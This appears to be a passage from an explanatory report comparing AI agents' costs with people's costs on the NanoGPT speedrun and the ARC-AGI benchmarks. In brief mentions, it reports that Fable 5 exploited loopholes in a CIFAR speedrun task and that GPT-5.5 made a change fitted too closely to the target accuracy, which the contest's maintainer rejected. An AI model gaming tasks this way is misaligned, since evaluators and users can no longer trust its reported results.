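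The cost of progress also depends on the starting point. METR estimates that each 1% improvement cost only about $200 before record 19, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques.

### The six agent runs

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, which trains the small model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked alone for up to five days, with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 for model use and computing combined.

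Training times vary slightly from one run to the next, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will sometimes get a fast time by luck. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The table gives the results for the two best, and its last three rows are calculated from METR's figures.

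| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after reruns | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of the speedup the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon in human hours, at $150 an hour | 22 | 15 |
| Accepted speedup | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |
| Human cost of the accepted speedup | $2,250 | $1,250 |

If Opus 4.8 spent its full $10,000, its cost ratio at the end of the run was about 0.38. Counting only accepted work, the ratio was about 0.23. Its horizon is about 1% of the $250,000 that METR estimates people have put into the contest.

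The maintainer liked some of the ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the target accuracy, such as GPT-5.5 freezing part of the model as soon as it came very close to that target.

### The cost of experiments

Ratios based on token prices leave out the cost of experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the total for most runs. At the expenditure horizon, the agent and the person cost the same, so the ratio is 1. Counting only the 10–30% spent on the model would raise it to between 3.3 and 10.

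People used far less computing. The two contributors each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on graphics chips across all their records. That is roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour at METR's rate. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR left this cost out of the human total, which makes people look slightly cheaper than they were.

METR considers its own scaffold inefficient, because agents with constant access to 32 chips had little reason to ration experiments. It expects a better scaffold to lower the agents' costs without changing the horizon much. In the invented example, halving what the agent spends to reach each speedup would raise its cost saving from $1,700 to $2,100. But if the agent still stalled at a 1.2% speedup, the horizon would stay at about $3,000, because that is what a person spends to reach the same speedup.

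Experiments can also make up most of the cost outside computing. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) compared an agent running on GPT-5.5, which chose the conditions for a chemical reaction, with an earlier campaign directed by people. The agent used $109.55 of model time and cost 13% less overall, a cost ratio of 1.15, mainly because it ran 23 experiments instead of 50.

The agent's best yield was 58.8%, compared with 70.9% for the full human campaign. The human campaign had reached 63.9% when it had spent as much on materials as the agent, so the agent was probably already past its expenditure horizon. The comparison covers one campaign on each side, and a human operator exchanged 69 messages with the agent.

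### How much the horizon depends on the human cost

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human cost. The speedup at each horizon is the horizon divided by the human cost per 1%.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Speedup at the horizon | GPT-5.5: horizon | Speedup at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
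| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR argues that the speedup at the horizon should be more stable than the horizon itself. This holds between $2,500 and $10,000 but not at $1,000, where people catch up almost immediately. At GDPval's median wage of $54 an hour, 16 hours would cost $864, so the choice of wage alone could reduce the horizon from thousands of dollars to about a hundred. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on the runs, so METR probably extrapolated it.

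Earlier AI work probably lowered the horizons. Record 78 already included improvements from agents, so the next agent had less left to find. METR counted four records credited to AI among the first 77. One agent found that the code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. The teams behind these records didn't disclose their computing costs, so cost ratios can't be calculated from them.

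The effect of prior training is harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on NanoGPT. METR says in one place that such training would make the measured horizon too short, and in another that it would make the agent look too good, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

METR found that models had memorized published solutions. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Opus 4.7's output included plans to apply known improvements, so METR excluded those runs. In the main trial, no model's output showed knowledge of records after number 78.

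### Newer models

METR's trial didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder noted. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers all three, along with 15 other models, in 153 runs on a different version of the contest. Contestants in that version try to train a model in as few steps as possible, according to Build Fast with AI's *ai news today august 24 2026* (2026). The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The table shows the share of that gap each model's best run closed, calculated from the published step counts.

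| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed as much of the gap in its first day as in the next 7.7 days, so its returns diminished but did not stop. It closed about twice as much as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's trial, and ten times as much as GPT-5.5. Its expenditure horizon is therefore probably longer than theirs, but how much longer is unclear because Prime Intellect doesn't give the dollar cost of the runs or of the human work. No model matched the human record, and some of the progress could come from memorized published solutions.

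*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found a similar difference on another speedrun, using CIFAR, a set of small images. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable 5 also introduced new ideas. As the title indicates, Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the task, so its results need the same checking as the NanoGPT runs.

All of these trials test agents working alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used AI to speed up a program that adapts an existing model to a new task. METR randomly assigned each person Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone in the comparison used AI, so the 1.8 measures the improvement from one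 model to another and isn't a time ratio against an unaided expert.

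## ARC Prize's human testing cost

ARC Prize compares models with members of the public on visual puzzles that aren't part of anyone's job, whereas METR's contest compares agents with people who do the kind of work being tested. ARC Prize's results are therefore weak evidence about professional work, but it lists a human cost per task next to each model's, so readers can calculate the ratio. Since 2025 it has used a human cost of $17 per task, though another reasonable method gives about $1.35.

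### The puzzles and the testers

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the puzzles in 2019 under the name Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole that matches it. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge.

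ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, came out in March 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report testing the candidate tasks on 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. The participants worked alone at computers in a conference room, over 515 sessions of 90 minutes. Each received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every task they solved. They came from many professions, and neither their occupation nor their experience with programming, maths or puzzles was clearly related to their results.

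The testers took a median of 2.2 minutes for each test grid they solved. About a third of the tasks have more than one test grid, and the average time to complete a task was 2.7 minutes.

### Where the $17 comes from

In its launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) says that the $17 reflects the session fee and the bonus. It set the fee with attendance in mind, because only 70% of the people who registered came. The post doesn't show the calculation, but dividing the testers' pay by the tasks they solved gives about the same figure:

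1. The testers solved 8,277 test grids in 515 sessions, or about 16 per session.
2. A task has about 1.35 test grids on average, so 16 grids make about 12 tasks.
3. A fee of $115 to $150 spread over 12 tasks is about $10 to $13 per task.
4. Adding the $5 bonus gives roughly $15 to $18.

This can't be exactly what ARC Prize did, since it published the $17 before the last testing session.

A tester who earned 12 bonuses made about $117 to $140 an hour, more than twice the $54 an hour that GDPval uses for lawyers, engineers and other experienced professionals. The difference reflects the cost of getting a roomful of people to come in for an afternoon, not the value of solving puzzles. ARC Prize believes the lowest realistic human cost is $2 to $5 per task, but reports $17 because that is the figure in its data.

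| How to price a solved task | Human cost |
|---|---|
| 2.7 minutes at an assumed $30 an hour | $1.35 |
| 2.7 minutes at GDPval's average of $54 an hour | $2.43 |
| A whole 90-minute session at $30 an hour, divided by 12 solved tasks | $3.75 |
| ARC Prize's estimate of the lowest realistic cost | $2 to $5 |
| ARC Prize's reported cost | $17 |

The first and third rows use the same hourly rate. The cost in the third row is nearly three times higher because it includes the tutorial, the survey and the time people spent on tasks they failed. The reported cost is almost 13 times the cost in the first row.

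ARC Prize has also changed its estimate of the human cost per task. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) put it at roughly $5 for the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. Three months later, ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 gave $17 for both sets.

### The 100% panel and the 60% person

In the launch table, the "human panel" scores 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and the average person scores 60%, both at $17 per task.

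The panel score counts a task as solved if at least two people solved it. The score is 100% because ARC Prize dropped every task that didn't meet this threshold. It would have been high even without this filter, because an average of about seven people attempted each test grid. If seven people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a task, at least two will succeed 98% of the time. The 100% score therefore shows that ordinary people can collectively solve every task, but a typical person solves far fewer.

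If the fees and bonuses above are right, ARC Prize paid the testers about $90,000 to $108,000 to try some 1,370 tasks, or $66 to $79 per task. The Decoder described the panel as ten experts who solved every task for about $17 per task, but the testers were not experts, and $17 would not have paid for a panel.

The $17 also seems to be calculated differently from the models' costs. ARC Prize divides a model's total cost by the number of tasks it tried, including the ones it failed. Doing the same for people gives about $9 to $11 per task.

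The 60% figure is one of several possible averages. Chollet and colleagues found that, with the unsolved tasks excluded, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% if every task counts equally. A model that scores 61% would therefore be above the human average on the first measure but below it on the other two.

### What o3 cost

ARC Prize's estimates of model costs have also changed. In December 2024, it tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models and later revised its estimate.

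| Estimate | Price it uses | Low compute, per task | High compute, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, March 2025 | o1-pro | $200 | n/a |
| ARC Prize, December 2025 | o3-pro, $80 per million tokens | $27 | $4,560 |
| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026 version | Not stated | $200 | $20,000 |

The last row has the most recent date but looks like an older estimate that nobody updated. Its two figures are also inconsistent. The high setting uses 172 times as much computing as the low one, so $200 at the low setting implies about $34,000 at the high one.

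The December 2025 revision was also incomplete. ARC Prize's table still lists $167 per task for 400 public tasks at the low setting, which matches the old token price. At $80 per million tokens, the cost would be about $22 per task.

ARC Prize has published different cost estimates for both people and the o3 preview, so the cost ratio for the same low-setting run depends on which estimates are used. Human cost divided by o3 cost is 0.025 if people cost $5 and o3 cost $200, and 0.63 if people cost $17 and o3 cost $27. The preview was more expensive than people in either case.

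The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a different model, so its results don't settle the matter. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2.9%, at $2.52 per task.

### ARC-AGI-2 since March 2025

At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, the best AI result was about 4%, for the o3 preview at $200 per task. This was an estimate based on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks carried over to the new set. Chollet and colleagues don't consider scores below 5% meaningful, since a model can reach them by luck or crude pattern-matching. The later price revision would also cut the $200 to about $27.

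Most other models at the time cost far less than $17 per task. DeepSeek's r1 cost $0.08 per task, a direct cost ratio of more than 200, but solved 0.3% of the tasks. To account for failed tasks, the table below divides each system's cost per task by its score. The last two columns compare the result with the highest and lowest human costs above.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | Cost ratio, people at $17 | Cost ratio, people at $1.35 |
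|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3 preview, low compute | about 4% | $200 | $5,000 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 | $22 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| December 2025 | Winner of the ARC Prize 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 | 20 | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's scaffold | 75% | under $8 | under $11 | above 1.6 | above 0.13 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 | $3.80 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
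| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 | 260 | 21 |

The June 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, and the contest winner's figures come from its results post (ARC Prize, 2025).

A system built by the startup Poetiq appears to have been the first to beat the average person for less than $17 a task. In early December 2025, Poetiq's best result was 54% at $30 per task, according to a copy of ARC Prize's results post on Longterm Wiki (2025). By December 25 it had reached 75% for under $8, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score is for the public tasks, which may have been in models' training data. On tasks that ARC Prize keeps mostly private, Opus 4.8 scored from 62.2% at $1.68 to 72.1% at $2.74, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

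Opus 4.8 is 4.5 times cheaper than a person if human testing costs $17 per solved task, but almost three times more expensive if it costs $1.35. DeepSeek V4 Flash is cheaper than a person at either price. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a cost of four cents per task and a score just above the 60% average.

Scores have kept rising. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from June to November 2026, of which 28 scored at least 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 18 at least 75%. GPT-6.2 scored highest, at 95.8%, so no model has matched the human panel's 100%. The list doesn't include costs.

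The annual contest gives a rough cost for scores above 90%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner solved 91.25% of the private tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The 2025 rules allowed about $50 of computing per submission, which is consistent with the $0.20 per task in the table. If the 2026 winner also spent about $0.20 per task, its cost ratio was about 78 using a human cost of $17 per task, or 6 using $1.35.

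Costs on the older puzzles have fallen even further. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 per task, slightly better than the o3 preview did 19 months earlier at an estimated $4,560. That is a fall of more than 200,000-fold, whereas Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. The o3 run is an extreme starting point because it drew 1,024 samples, a very expensive way to gain 12 points. But even the low setting, which scored worse, cost $27 per task, over 1,300 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

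Familiarity with the puzzles probably explains part of the fall. ARC-AGI-1's format has been public since 2019, and OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks. The people in ARC Prize's sessions had only a short tutorial on the interface.

### ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of allowed actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing.

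ARC-AGI-3 scores models against people in actions instead of dollars. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the model's action count on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it gets less than full credit for that level.

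Again, the human reference isn't a typical person. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48%.

The best models went from about 0.5% in March to 7.8% in July, for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored between 38.6% and 99.9%, depending on its settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the whole test:

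| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other scaffold also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, which raised the score by at least 36 points and cut the cost by at least a third at every effort level shown.

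Higher effort made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves, and each move required a call to the model.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. R&D World reports that Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level, so a person made about 2.1 moves for each of Astra's. This ratio measures moves, not time or cost. A person may make a move in a second, while a model may write thousands of tokens before making one, but the score counts both moves equally.

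Astra could easily have cost more than a paid human player. Its cheapest run in the table cost $17,332, which would pay for 116 to 151 sessions at the ARC-AGI-2 session fees, or about 170 to 230 hours of play. Astra was cheaper than a single paid player only if that player would have needed longer than that to finish the games.

The scaffold still made a large difference in November. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it could keep its reasoning but 70.3% in the standard scaffold, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.
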